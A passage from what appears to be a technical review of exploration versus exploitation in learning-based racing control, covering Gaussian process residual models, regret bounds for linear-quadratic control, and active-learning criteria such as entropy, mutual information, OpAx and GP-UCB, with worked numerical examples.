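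A better planner accounts for some of the gain. The method of Su and colleagues also collects data only by driving its current plan, yet it levelled off near 9.55 s while the full loop reached 8.75 s. Its planner kept predicting about 8.95 s, and further laps did not close the 0.6 s gap. Nam and colleagues attribute this gap to the planner, which does not account for how well the car can track the trajectory. They also criticise the method for evaluating the learned correction before the optimisation starts. Su and colleagues compute the correction along the previous solution and hold it constant during the optimisation, because including the GP would make the problem much harder to solve. The planner therefore cannot predict how the correction would change if the car drove differently.

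This plateau meets the definition of stalling, because new laps barely changed the plan and a better plan existed. But missing data may not have been the cause. The car's own laps already contradicted the planner's prediction, and a different planner found a faster lap without deliberate exploration. The shape of the candidate laps also mattered. When Nam and colleagues replaced the wavelets with ordinary curves through ten control points, their loop reached only 9.7 s after ten iterations.

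In their own experiments in Gran Turismo Sport, Su and colleagues collected data that were too narrow. Their controller tracked the planned trajectories so closely, even in the first few iterations, that the measurements clustered around them. The GP was then inaccurate elsewhere, and the planner could produce trajectories that the car was unable to follow. To address this, they started each optimisation from the previous trajectory and took only a single step. This stabilised the loop, and the lap time converged. It averaged 78.95 s over the iterations, compared with 79.78 s without any learned correction. But small steps also keep new data close to old data, so convergence does not show that the final line was the best available.

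On the initial lap, however, Su and colleagues had the car follow a line chosen for low curvature instead of the predicted fastest line, because they had found that the more diverse data improved the models' predictions.

### The tests started from an optimistic model

Nam and colleagues' simulations may have been unusually favourable to exploitation. In all 15 scenarios, the nominal physics model used a friction coefficient of 1.2 and the true value lay between 0.8 and 1.2, so the model never underestimated friction. In the scenario in the table, it predicted a lap of 6.93 s, but the car took 11.2 s.

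As the previous section explained, exploitation corrects this kind of error on its own, because untried laps are predicted to be fast until the car drives them. The lap times fit this account. In the five iterations for which Nam and colleagues give figures, the full loop predicted laps of 8.75 to 9.0 s, while the real lap time fell from 9.5 s in the first iteration to 8.75 s in the tenth.

A harder test would reverse the error, with a nominal friction coefficient of 0.8 and a true value of 1.2. The planner would then begin with a slow lap that the car could follow easily, and learning could stall there. Low-speed measurements might reveal some of the extra grip through the tyres' stiffness, but they are less informative about the grip limit.

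Engineers could avoid the problem by always starting with an optimistic model, but this weakens the claim that exploitation is safe. Xue and colleagues warn that model errors are especially dangerous when the model overestimates the handling limit. In Nam and colleagues' simulations, the car that used only the optimistic physics model made large tracking errors and eventually hit the edge of the track.

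### Exploration inside the simulator

Nam and colleagues do use a formula that balances exploration against exploitation. Let $\theta$ be the ten numbers that describe a candidate lap. After $n$ simulated laps, a GP predicts the lap time of each candidate with mean $\mu_n(\theta)$ and standard deviation $\sigma_n(\theta)$. The next candidate minimises

$$\mu_n(\theta) - \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma_n(\theta),$$

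where a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to uncertain candidates.

The uncertainty in this formula, $\sigma_n$, concerns what the simulator will return, not how the real car will behave. Suppose the simulator gives 9.93 s for a line on which the real car would take 8.8 s. Before the trial, $\sigma_n$ is high there and the search may well choose this line. Afterwards, $\sigma_n$ is close to zero and the search treats the line as slow, although the car has never driven it. A second GP, the residual model, has its own variance, which would show that the simulator is unreliable on this line, but the formula does not include it.

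The formula therefore makes the planner less likely to get stuck in a local optimum of the learned model. It cannot correct the model, because all the real data come from the lap with the shortest simulated time.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

Nam and colleagues prove that their loop eventually comes close to the best lap that ten numbers can describe. They assume that the largest error of the residual model, over all states and inputs, falls to zero as data accumulate, and that each search finds a lap within some margin $\delta$ of the best one under the current model.

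Let $J(\theta)$ be the true lap time and $\hat J_j(\theta)$ the simulated lap time in iteration $j$. If $\theta_j$ is the lap that the car drives and $\theta^*$ is the best lap, the time lost is the sum of three differences:

$$J(\theta_j)-J(\theta^*) = \left[J(\theta_j)-\hat J_j(\theta_j)\right] + \left[\hat J_j(\theta_j)-\hat J_j(\theta^*)\right] + \left[\hat J_j(\theta^*)-J(\theta^*)\right].$$

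The first bracket is the prediction error on the lap that the car drives, which new data from that lap can reduce. The middle bracket is at most $\delta$. The last bracket is the amount by which the model overestimates the time of the best lap, which may be unlike any lap the car has driven. If the residual model becomes accurate everywhere, this bracket vanishes too, which proves the theorem. But data from laps around one trajectory cannot ensure accuracy everywhere, and the method assumes that such accuracy is unnecessary.

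The braking example from the previous section shows how the guarantee can fail. The controller brakes at point 0, where it correctly predicts a time of 9.5 s. The best choice is point 2, which would take 8.8 s, but the controller predicts 9.93 s there. The three brackets are 0, $-0.43$ and 1.13 s, and they sum to the 0.7 s that the car loses on every lap.

The decomposition also shows that the theorem holds under weaker assumptions than Nam and colleagues make. The model can be badly wrong about most laps, as long as it is accurate on the laps the car drives and does not overestimate the time of the best lap. An optimistic model meets the second condition from the start, which may be why the loop did well in simulation.

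### Linear systems and the price of added noise

In linear-quadratic control, theorists have worked out how much exploration a learning controller needs. The system follows

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t,$$

where $w_t$ is a random disturbance and the matrices $A$ and $B$ are unknown. Regret is the total cost over $T$ steps minus the cost that the optimal controller would have incurred with full knowledge of $A$ and $B$. If a controller stalls, its regret grows in proportion to $T$, because it overpays by the same average amount at every step.

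Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved that if the estimates of $A$ and $B$ are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, and $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the certainty-equivalent controller exceeds the optimal cost by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. The one-state example in the previous section shows why, because its excess cost for a gain $k$ is $2(k-1/2)^2$, so halving the error in the gain reduces the excess to a quarter. With larger errors, a controller that explicitly allows for model uncertainty has a better guarantee of keeping the system stable.

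The estimates still have to improve, and for this the controller adds random noise to its inputs. If the noise has variance $s^2$, it costs about $s^2$ per step, or $Ts^2$ in total. The noise also makes $A$ and $B$ measurable with an error of about $1/(s\sqrt{T})$. The squared error is $1/(s^2T)$, so over $T$ steps it costs about $1/s^2$. Leaving out constants, the regret is therefore

$$Ts^2 + \frac{1}{s^2}.$$

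This is smallest when $s^2 = 1/\sqrt{T}$, which gives a regret of $2\sqrt{T}$. With 10,000 steps, the best noise variance is 0.01 and the regret is about 200, or 0.02 per step. So the noise can fade over time at almost the same rate as the price variation that den Boer and Zwart found sufficient for a seller.

Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, showed that when $A$ and $B$ are both unknown, no algorithm can improve on this $\sqrt{T}$ regret rate in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. They ask whether other problems are equally easy to explore or whether linear-quadratic control is "a fluke". *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) criticises added noise as undirected and replaces it with a bonus for uncertainty, which also gives regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. The growth rate therefore gives no reason to prefer either method,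 although one may still work better over a limited number of steps.

These theorems support simple exploration, not exploitation alone. The controller accepts worse performance from the added noise in order to learn, which is exploration by definition.

The disturbances $w_t$ occur anyway, but they cannot always replace the added noise. Under a fixed rule $u_t = Kx_t$, the data determine only the combination $A+BK$, not $A$ and $B$ separately. The one-state example had this problem, and *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee, 2026) describes its general form. In racing, good tracking also suppresses the disturbances' effect on the car's path, as Su and colleagues found when their data clustered around the plan.

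### When the optimal controller hides what matters

Free variation can be enough if the engineer already knows part of the system. When $B$ is known, $A+BK$ determines $A$. Vignola and colleagues cite proofs that certainty equivalence then achieves regret that grows only as a power of $\log T$, without continued exploration. The same is true when $A$ is known, as long as the optimal controller uses all its inputs in sufficiently varied ways.

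This last condition can fail. Suppose that a system has two inputs and follows

$$x' = x + b_1u_1 + b_2u_2 + \text{noise},$$

where only $b_1$ and $b_2$ are unknown and each step costs $x'^2+u_1^2+u_2^2$. The best inputs are

$$u_i = -\frac{b_i\,x}{1+b_1^2+b_2^2}.$$

If the controller's estimates are $b_1 = 1$ and $b_2 = 0$, it sets $u_1 = -x/2$ and never uses the second input. The measurements can confirm that $b_1$ is 1 but contain no information about $b_2$. If $b_2$ is really 1, the controller's loss per step is $x^2/2$, apart from the noise, when it could be $x^2/3$.

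*Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems* (Ziemann and Sandberg, 2022) studies systems whose optimal policy is uninformative, meaning that some change in the system would alter the policy but can't be detected from the data collected under it. The two-input system is one of these when the true $b_2$ is zero, because the optimal controller never uses the second input but would do so if $b_2$ changed even slightly. In earlier work on systems with a known $A$, Ziemann and Sandberg proved that regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ is unavoidable near such a system.

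A rough calculation shows where the $\sqrt{T}$ comes from. Suppose the state and the noise each have a mean square of 1. Ignoring a small $b_2$ adds about $b_2^2/4$ to the loss at each step. Measuring $b_2$ to within its own size requires second inputs whose squares add up to about $1/b_2^2$, which adds the same amount to the total loss. With 10,000 steps and $b_2 = 0.1$, ignoring the second input adds about 25 in total and testing it adds about 100. If $T$ grows and $b_2$ shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, both amounts grow in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so the added loss is of that order whether the controller ignores the second input or tests it.

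Ziemann and Sandberg left open whether slow learning occurs only near uninformative policies. *Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) answers this question for systems close to a known nominal model. Liu calls a change in the system invisible if it does not affect the data under the nominal optimal controller. Regret can grow as slowly as $\log T$ if every invisible change leaves the optimal controller the same, but regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ is unavoidable if some invisible change would require a different controller. A controller therefore does not need to learn parts of the system that do not affect the best action.

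This freedom is limited. Liu also proves that if $A$ is invertible and every input has a cost, the condition holds only when data from the optimal controller identify all the unknown parameters.

Vignola and colleagues show that the condition is easier to meet when the objective does not penalise some inputs. In the one-state system $x' = ax + bu$, a controller that minimises only $x'^2$ should use the gain $a/b$. Under this gain, the only changes the data cannot reveal are those that multiply $a$ and $b$ by the same factor, and these leave $a/b$ unchanged. A wrong gain also produces a prediction error, which is the same advantage that hitting a target has over setting a price. The model always predicts $x' = 0$, and only the correct gain brings the state to zero.

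When the condition holds, the algorithm of Vignola and colleagues achieves regret of order $\log^2 T$. It first explores by adding noise, for a period that grows only as $\log T$, and then exploits while continuing to update its model. Even in this favourable case, the controller starts with deliberate exploration, and the engineer must supply an initial controller that keeps the system stable.

Over a race, the difference between these growth rates may not matter much. Su and colleagues' controller acted 20 times a second, so a 79-second lap has about 1,600 steps. After 10,000 steps, or about six laps, $\sqrt{T}$ is 100 and $\log^2 T$ is 85. After a million steps they are clearly different, at 1,000 and 191, but that takes more than 600 laps. Over a few dozen laps, the constants that these rates leave out could easily matter more than the difference in rates.

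### What carries over to nonlinear systems

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control*, prove a similar result for nonlinear systems and repeated tasks. The controller completes a run, updates its model and starts again. The engineer knows the form of the equations but not the values of a finite set of parameters. If data from the optimal policy reveal all of these parameters, regret grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of runs. The algorithm first explores with a separate policy until its parameter estimates are close to the true values, then needs no exploratory noise. If the optimal policy is less informative, they prove a worse rate, with regret growing as the square root of the number of runs.

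A racing car could plausibly meet their condition if its model had only a few unknown tyre parameters. A fast lap includes hard braking and cornering near the limit of grip, which depend strongly on friction and tyre stiffness. With good estimates of these parameters, the model can also predict how the car will behave in corners and at speeds that the loop has not tried, as long as the tyre equations hold there.

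The condition is much harder to meet with a GP residual model, because each unvisited region adds unknowns that data from the current lap barely constrain. Some of these unknowns don't matter because no fast lap would pass through those regions, but others determine whether a different line would be faster. Exploitation alone is therefore easier to defend for a physical model with a few parameters than for a flexible GP.

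*Interactive Semi-Parametric On-Track Learning for Vehicle Dynamics in Autonomous Racing* (2026) compares several models within one tracking controller, all trained on the same data set. Its results suggest that combining a physical model with a GP can make better use of the same data. Adding a GP to fixed physical parameters still left a large error in one of the predicted quantities, probably because the GP had to correct for wrong parameters as well as missing physics. Alternately updating the physical parameters and the GP gave the smallest tracking errors and the shortest lap time of the learned models, close to the results with the true dynamics. However, all the cars followed a given reference trajectory, so the experiment did not test whether they could find a faster line.

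Lap-time problems also lack the flat optimum that keeps losses from small deviations low in linear-quadratic control. The fastest lap usually runs along limits, such as the edge of the track or the maximum grip of the tyres. If the car needs a margin of size $s$ for random variation, it loses time roughly in proportion to $s$ instead of $s^2$. With $s = 0.1$, and again leaving out constants, the loss per step is 0.1 instead of 0.01. Without the margin, the same variation can put the car off the track.

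## The view that a controller should seek out what its model does not know

When a controller drives every lap along the same line, its GP residual model remains uncertain about much of the operating range, and the posterior variance shows where. Supporters of active learning want the controller to drive some runs in those uncertain regions, even if they look slow, until the model is good across the whole range. The planner then no longer overestimates the time of the best lap, which is the error that keeps a controller on a slower lap when it only exploits its current model.

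In the braking example, a controller that goes where the variance is highest brakes at point 2 on the second lap and finds the 8.8 s lap. It would brake there even if point 2 were slow. On the third lap it would try point 1, where the variance is still 0.35, regardless of the first two lap times.

A broadly accurate model also remains useful when the task changes. In *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023) point out that a controller learning a single task collects its data where that task's rewards are high. Its model can then fail elsewhere, and a new objective may require many more runs. A model that is accurate everywhere would let the planner solve the new task without further data.

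### Steering towards missing data

In ordinary active learning, the learner can measure anywhere. Krause, Singh and Guestrin (2008), in *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes*, study where to put a limited number of sensors, for example to map the temperature in a laboratory. With fixed kernel settings, the readings do not affect the variance, so all the locations can be chosen in advance. Finding the best set is computationally hard, but adding one location at a time achieves at least $1-1/e$, about 63%, of the best possible value of the paper's recommended criterion.

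A controller first has to drive the system to the informative point, using a model that may be wrong anywhere along the way. *Actively Learning Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Buisson-Fenet, Solowjow and Trimpe, 2019) lists several consequences. The system may not be able to reach the chosen point in the available time, or may miss it because the planner has only estimated dynamics. The set of reachable points also changes as the system moves, which invalidates the 63% guarantee from sensor-placement theory. But the system also takes useful measurements on the way, which that theory does not count.

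The measured values also matter, because they change the posterior mean that the planner uses to predict where its inputs will lead. The planner therefore needs to revise its exploration plan as data arrive.

### What counts as informative

The simplest criterion is to visit the input $z$ with the largest posterior variance $\sigma^2(z)$. This should be the variance of the unknown function, excluding measurement noise. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that some exploration bonuses do not separate missing knowledge from randomness that more data cannot remove. A controller with such a bonus could keep returning to an input only because its outcomes are noisy.

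A run produces many measurements, and entropy extends the idea to all of them. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Let $Z$ be the set of inputs that a run would visit and $\Sigma_Z$ the joint posterior covariance matrix of the function values there. The entropy of the run's measurements is then

$$H(Z) = \tfrac12 \log\det\left(2\pi e\,(\Sigma_Z+\sigma_n^2 I)\right).$$

The determinant is large when the separate variances are large and the function values are only weakly correlated.

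Mutual information instead asks how much the run would reveal about a chosen set of reference points $R$. If $\Sigma_R$ is the covariance matrix at those points now and $\Sigma_{R|Z}$ is the matrix after the run, the mutual information is

$$I(Z;R) = \tfrac12 \log\frac{\det \Sigma_R}{\det \Sigma_{R|Z}}.$$

These criteria can lead to different choices even on a simple problem. One example has five points in a row, numbered 0 to 4 and one length scale apart, with $\sigma_f = 1$, $\sigma_n = 0.1$ and no initial data. All five variances start at 1, so the points tie under the variance criterion. The table compares two ways of placing two measurements. Its third column gives the mutual information between the measurements and noisy readings at the other three points.

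| Measured points | Entropy of the measurements | Information about the other points | Variance left, summed over all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | 2.848 | 0.63 | 2.25 |
| 1 and 3 | 2.839 | 1.12 | 1.64 |

By the entropy criterion, the two ends of the row are narrowly the best choice, because they are the least correlated. But a measurement at an end has neighbours on one side only, so it provides less information about the rest of the row. Krause and colleagues observed the same effect in real sensor networks, where the entropy criterion placed sensors along the borders of the area and wasted part of what they could measure. They recommend choosing sensor locations by their mutual information with the locations that have no sensor.

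If the reference points $R$ include the measured points, mutual information ranks runs of equal length exactly as entropy does, because the noise contributes the same amount to each run. Papers that maximise "information about the dynamics" are therefore often using an entropy criterion.

Alpcan (2011), in *Dual Control with Active Learning using Gaussian Process Regression*, starts from a broader aim, the reduction in entropy summed over the whole region. Because this takes a lot of computation, Alpcan proposes going to the point of largest variance as a rough approximation. In the five-point example, this approximation leads the controller to the worse of the two pairs, because the largest variance after a first measurement at point 0 is at point 4.

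### Counting the same information twice

Computing a joint covariance matrix for every candidate run is slow, so many planners add up a separate term for each step, which ignores the correlation between steps. By the chain rule, the entropy of two measurements is the entropy of the first plus the entropy that remains in the second once the first is known. If the two inputs are close together, the first measurement reveals most of the second.

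With $\sigma_f = 1$ and $\sigma_n = 0.1$, a single measurement gives $\tfrac12\log(1+100) = 2.31$ units of information about the function. A run of ten measurements at the same input gives $\tfrac12\log(1+1000) = 3.45$ units, but a planner that simply added the individual values would count 23.1. Suppose a second run takes ten measurements at widely spaced, nearly uncorrelated points where earlier data have already reduced the variance to 0.8. Its sum is 22.0, with almost no double counting. The first run has the higher sum, although it yields less than a sixth as much information.

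A racing controller that takes 20 measurements a second will often take several within one length scale, so the error is not unusual. It biases the planner toward staying where the variance is high. Updating the model during the run limits this effect, because the variance there falls as soon as the first measurements arrive.

### Planning a whole path

Buisson-Fenet and colleagues plan a path that maximises the sum of the separate entropies along it, using the GP mean to predict the path. They acknowledge that this sum is only an upper bound on the joint entropy. One version of their method replans at every step, while another needs less computation because it carries out the whole plan before updating the model. They compared both versions with a method that first picks the most uncertain point and then steers towards it, and with a planner that looks only one step ahead. They also tested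 two standard signals that ignore the model, an input that switches pseudo-randomly between two levels and a sine wave of changing frequency.

The tests used five simulated systems, from a pendulum to the half-cheetah, a running robot with 18 state variables. Every method collected the same number of measurements. The table gives the final model's average root mean square error (RMSE) over a region chosen in advance; lower is better.

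| Method | Pendulum | Two-link arm | Double pendulum on cart | Unicycle | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path, replanned every step | 1.4 | 5.2 | 1.79 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Path, carried out in full | 2.5 | 5.0 | 1.79 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Target first, then steering | 5.8 | 6.9 | 2.03 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| One step ahead | 9.9 | 11.3 | 1.92 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Random binary input | 5.7 | 5.2 | 2.00 | 3.3 | 5.1 |
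| Sine wave | 9.0 | 11.1 | 1.89 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

Planning a whole path clearly beat looking one step ahead. It also beat a random binary input by a large margin on the pendulum and a small one on the unicycle, but did no better on the two-link arm. A pendulum needs sustained, well-timed pushes to swing high, whereas random torques already move the arm through much of its range.

Higher coverage did not always produce a better model. On the half-cheetah, the one-step planner visited 67% of the region and the planner that executed its full paths visited 65%, but the one-step planner had the larger error.

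Le and Nghiem (2021), in *A Receding Horizon Approach for Simultaneous Active Learning and Control*, replaced the sum with the log determinant of the joint covariance matrix and tested the method on a simulated racing car. To make the calculation fast enough, they repeatedly approximated the problem with a convex one around the current solution. For learning during a race, planning five steps (one second) ahead took 0.104 s on average, which fits within the 0.2 s between control updates.

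In one experiment, the car first explored an open area. Three GPs started with 25 measurements, and the planner collected 50 more, chosen only for the information they would provide. With the resulting model, the car followed its reference line accurately on two tracks. When the model was instead learned from an equally long experiment with random inputs, the car could not complete a lap without hitting the border.

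In another experiment, the car had no practice area and had to learn while following the reference line, so the planner minimised tracking error minus a weighted entropy term. The models started with 50 measurements, and the car collected 100 more on the track. The table compares this car with one that only tracked the line.

| Predicted change in | RMSE with active learning | RMSE without |
|---|---|---|
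| First position coordinate | 0.036 | 0.063 |
| Second position coordinate | 0.041 | 0.114 |
| Heading | 0.015 | 0.038 |

The exploring car weaved around the reference line for the first 100 steps. It then tracked the line well on the rest of the track and on a second track it had not seen, which supports the argument that a broad model helps with later planning. The other car ran into the borders when the track became more complicated. But both cars followed a given reference line, so the result does not show that exploration finds a faster one. The simulation also left out tyre slip, the hardest part of a real racing car to model.

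### Optimism about information

A planner that predicts its path with the GP mean may overlook an informative place because the mean wrongly suggests that the system cannot get there. OpAx, the method of Sukhija and colleagues, deals with this through optimism. In each run it looks for the policy that maximises

$$\sum_t \sum_j \log\left(1+\frac{\sigma_j^2(z_t)}{\sigma_n^2}\right),$$

where $j$ runs over the components of the state and $t$ over the time steps. Half this sum is an upper bound on the information that the run provides, so OpAx also counts neighbouring points twice. Its new element is the model that predicts the path:

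$$\hat x_{t+1} = \mu(\hat x_t,u_t) + \beta\,\sigma(\hat x_t,u_t)\,\eta_t + w_t.$$

Here $w_t$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets the width of the confidence interval. The planner chooses each component of $\eta_t$ between $-1$ and $1$, and this multiplies the corresponding component of $\sigma$. These choices act as extra inputs that let the planner select any plausible outcome. It then plans the run that would be most informative if the dynamics were as favorable as the data allow. If the real system departs from the planned path, it does so where the model was uncertain, and the run still provides a measurement there.

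Sukhija and colleagues prove that the uncertainty eventually vanishes everywhere the system can go, if the kernel suits the true dynamics. After $N$ runs of $T$ steps, the largest remaining variance on any path, averaged over the noise, is at most of order

$$\beta_N\,T^{3/2}\sqrt{\gamma_N/N}.$$

The quantity $\gamma_N$ is the most information that $N$ runs could provide. For the squared-exponential kernel it grows only as a power of $\log N$, so the bound shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt N$, and making it ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many runs. The theorem rules out a permanent stall caused by lack of data, but its guarantee is weak for a team with only a few dozen laps.

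In simulation, OpAx learned faster than applying random inputs did, but optimism made little difference. On a pendulum with a GP model, a planner that used the model's mean prediction did about as well. With ensembles of neural networks, OpAx reached slightly lower uncertainty than the mean planner. It also matched or beat the other exploration methods on a simulated robot arm with four movable blocks, a system with 58 state variables.

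A more informative comparison was with H-UCRL, an optimistic method that explores for one particular task. OpAx matched H-UCRL on the tasks H-UCRL had trained for. On new tasks for the same systems, such as running backwards after learning to run forwards, OpAx and the other general exploration methods did much better than H-UCRL. General exploration therefore helped when the objective changed, but it was no better than task-directed exploration for a single repeated task, which is usually closer to a racing team's situation.

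### When exploration itself stalls

A controller that seeks uncertainty can also get stuck. If it has learned everything within reach of its current state, the variance along every short path is close to zero. Small changes to the path then barely alter the score, so an optimiser that works by small changes has no direction to follow, even if large unknown regions lie just beyond the planning horizon.

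Reichel and Hirche (2026), in *Active Learning of Flows from Curve Observations using Gaussian Processes*, address this with a different objective and an adjustable horizon. They consider systems of the form

$$\dot x = f(x,u) + r(x),$$

where $f$ is known and $r$, the unknown part, depends only on the state. Their planner minimises the posterior variance of $r$ that would remain after the run, integrated over the whole domain. A point far from the path can therefore influence the plan, as long as the kernel gives it some correlation with states that the path could reach.

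They also treat the path as a continuous curve of measurements. The usual variance formula needs the inverse of a matrix with one row per measurement, and this matrix grows without limit as the measurements get closer together. Reichel and Hirche replace it with an integral equation. For each reference point $x_i$, they find a weight function $a(t)$ that satisfies

$$\int_0^T k(x(t),x(s))\,a(s)\,ds + \alpha\,a(t) = k(x(t),x_i),$$

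and the remaining variance at $x_i$ is then approximately

$$k(x_i,x_i) - \int_0^T k(x_i,x(t))\,a(t)\,dt.$$

The small constant $\alpha$ takes the place of the noise variance in the ordinary formula, and the approximation becomes exact as $\alpha$ goes to zero. The exact value depends only on which states the curve passes through, so staying longer in a state does not improve it. Reichel and Hirche also derive the gradient of the objective with respect to the input, which lets an optimiser improve the whole path at once.

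Their second planner ends the path when the real system may have strayed too far from it. Let $d(t)$ be a bound, valid with high probability, on the distance between the planned and actual states. It starts at zero and grows as

$$\dot d = L\,d + \beta\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \sigma_j^2(x(t))}.$$

The first term describes how existing deviation compounds, and the second adds new deviation where the model is uncertain. The plan must end before $d$ exceeds a limit $M$. This planner limits how much deviation can occur, whereas OpAx assumes the most favorable deviation.

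The horizon then adapts to what the model knows. If the square root in the formula has a constant value $s$, the longest allowed plan is

$$T = \frac1L\log\left(1+\frac{LM}{\beta s}\right).$$

With the values Reichel and Hirche used, $L = 2$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $M = 2$, $T$ is 0.29 for $s = 10$, 1.1 for $s = 1$ and 2.2 for $s = 0.1$. The controller plans short moves through unknown territory and longer ones through familiar territory, which it may need to cross to find anything new. Reichel and Hirche measure progress along a plan by $d$ instead of time, so every plan ends at $d = M$ and they don't also have to search over the end time.

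They tested the planners on a simulated mass with a spring and damper, whose two state variables each range from $-10$ to $10$. They compared them with the path planner of Buisson-Fenet and colleagues. Each planner ran with the same 15 kernel settings in three experiments, starting with no data, with 100 measurements from a central square, or with 120 measurements from a ring around the starting point. The table shows how much each planner reduced the model error when it replanned at every step, giving the median over the kernel settings and, in brackets, the best result. The error with no data was 13.4.

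| Planner | No initial data | Known square | Known ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance along the path | 12.66 (13.31) | 0.03 (7.43) | 0.45 (5.98) |
| Remaining variance, fixed horizon | 12.71 (13.17) | 0.04 (10.60) | 0.63 (8.58) |
| Remaining variance, deviation limit | 9.41 (12.47) | 4.76 (7.28) | 2.99 (5.31) |

Without initial data, the simple variance planner did as well as any other, and the deviation limit slowed learning. When the state started inside a known region, both planners with a fixed horizon learned almost nothing for most kernel settings, while the one with the deviation limit escaped the region. The new objective was not enough by itself in the median case, although it gave the best results when the kernel was favourable. Reichel and Hirche conclude that information-based criteria help particularly when the state is in an unidentified region, but their tables show the clearest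 advantage when it starts in an identified one.

This matters for iterative control because a racing loop always starts in a known region, around its current lap. But the evidence comes from one small linear system with noise-free measurements, and Reichel and Hirche measured only model error. They also set the constants in the deviation bound by hand. Setting $L$ too low for a car would allow long plans that the car could not follow.

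### Knowledge that no good plan uses

The main objection to this view is that most of what a controller could learn is useless to it. A criterion that weights all uncertainty equally leads a car to spin, crawl through a fast corner or brake on a straight, because the model is uncertain about these maneuvers.

The amount of driving needed to explore depends heavily on the number of inputs to the residual model. If each input covers a range of ten length scales, the three inputs used by Benciolini and colleagues give 1,000 cells one length scale wide, and the five used by Nam and colleagues give 100,000. A lap with 1,600 measurements has more than enough data points for 1,000 cells, although no single lap would reach them all. Visiting 100,000 cells would take at least 63 laps, even if no two measurements fell in the same cell, and the car would spend most of those laps driving in ways that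 never occur in a fast lap.

In *Localized active learning of Gaussian process state space models*, Capone, Noske and colleagues (2020) argue that a globally accurate model could require infinitely many measurements if the state space is unbounded, while many tasks, such as balancing a pendulum, need accuracy only in one region. Their algorithm, LocAL, covers the region of interest with reference points and finds the single input that has the highest mutual information with those points. MPC then steers the system towards that input, using the GP mean to predict the path. In their tests, LocAL planned ten steps, applied the first seven control inputs and then chose a new target.

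LocAL modelled the region of interest better than a greedy entropy method on all four simulated systems tested, each started from 50 different states. On a one-dimensional system, the entropy method explored a much wider range of states but modelled the region less well. On a system whose two state variables were both unbounded, it moved away from the region and had not improved the model there after 400 steps. On the pendulum and on a cart with a pole, LocAL's results also varied less between starting states. Part of LocAL's advantage may come from planning further ahead, since the entropy method was greedy.

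*Information-theoretic receding-horizon active learning of nonlinear dynamical systems*, by Arbelaiz, Arora and Pillow (2026), combines two steps that LocAL keeps separate: choosing a target and steering towards it. Their planner scores each candidate sequence of inputs by how much the whole resulting path should reveal about each reference point, averaged over the region. Scoring the points one by one avoids the tendency of joint entropy to favour the borders. The model is a Bayesian regression on 75 fixed nonlinear functions, which serves the same purpose as a GP but takes less computation to update.

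They tested it on a noisy system with two stable states. If undisturbed, the system tends to stay near one state and keeps producing similar data. Each experiment allowed 250 measurements. Planning up to 15 steps ahead generally worked better than planning two, because a longer plan could push the system across the barrier between the two states. The planner clearly beat white noise of equal power. Pink noise, whose slow fluctuations push in one direction for longer, worked best among the simple alternatives.

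A localised criterion saves many runs, but someone has to choose the region. In the braking example, an engineer who limited the region to points 0 and 1 would never send the car to point 2, where the fast lap is. Reichel and Hirche cite a method that limits the region to the points on a trajectory the robot must track. In a racing loop, that would improve the model around the current lap but might not end the stall. A wide region avoids this mistake but brings back much of the wasted driving.

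Even a well-chosen region contains many things that are not worth learning. Neither LocAL's formula nor the averaged one of Arbelaiz and colleagues includes lap time, so two equally uncertain corners get the same priority, even if better data could save half a second in one and nothing in the other.

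## The view that exploration should be bought only where it could improve control

A measurement is useful to a controller only if some possible result would lead to a better plan. If braking on a straight loses time under every plausible model, measuring exactly how much would not improve the plan. On this view, the performance that a trial run is expected to lose should be weighed against the expected improvement in later runs.

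In the braking example, the car has recorded 9.5 s at point 0, and the GP predicts 9.93 s at point 2, so trying point 2 is expected to lose 0.43 s. The car can then keep point 2 if the lap is faster than 9.5 s and go back to point 0 if not. Averaged over the GP's predictions, this choice saves 0.22 s on every later lap, which makes up for the lost time after two more laps. Point 1 is the better one to try, since it is expected to lose only 0.20 s and save 0.23 s per later lap. Neither is worth trying on the last lap of a race, because there are no later laps on which to save time.

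This calculation leaves out what a trial at one point reveals about the other, and it looks only one trial ahead. A full calculation over whole trajectories would require solving Feldbaum's intractable problem, so practical methods approximate it.

### Optimism

An optimistic controller chooses the plan that would be best under the most favourable model consistent with the data. If "consistent" means within two standard deviations of the mean, the optimistic lap times for the three braking points are 9.50, 8.11 and 7.95 s. The car brakes at point 2 and finds the 8.8 s lap. The GP then predicts 9.09 s at point 1 with a standard deviation of 0.59 s. This gives an optimistic time of 7.91 s, so the car tries point 1 next. After that, it keeps using whichever point was fastest.

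The variance-seeking controller makes the same two trials whatever the results, but the optimistic controller uses each result to choose what to do next. If braking at point 2 had taken 12 s, the optimistic time at point 1 would be 9.61 s. That is slower than the 9.5 s already recorded, so the car would return to point 0 without testing point 1.

The number of standard deviations determines where the car explores. Below 0.25 it never leaves point 0, between 0.25 and 1.2 it tries point 1 first, and above 1.2 it tries point 2 first.

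Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, analyse this rule, which they call GP-UCB (for "upper confidence bound"). For lap times, where lower is better, trial $t$ uses the option $x$ that minimises $\mu_{t-1}(x)-\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)$. Nam and colleagues apply this formula to simulated laps. Srinivas and colleagues reject following the mean alone, because it tends to get stuck, and following the variance alone, because it wastes trials.

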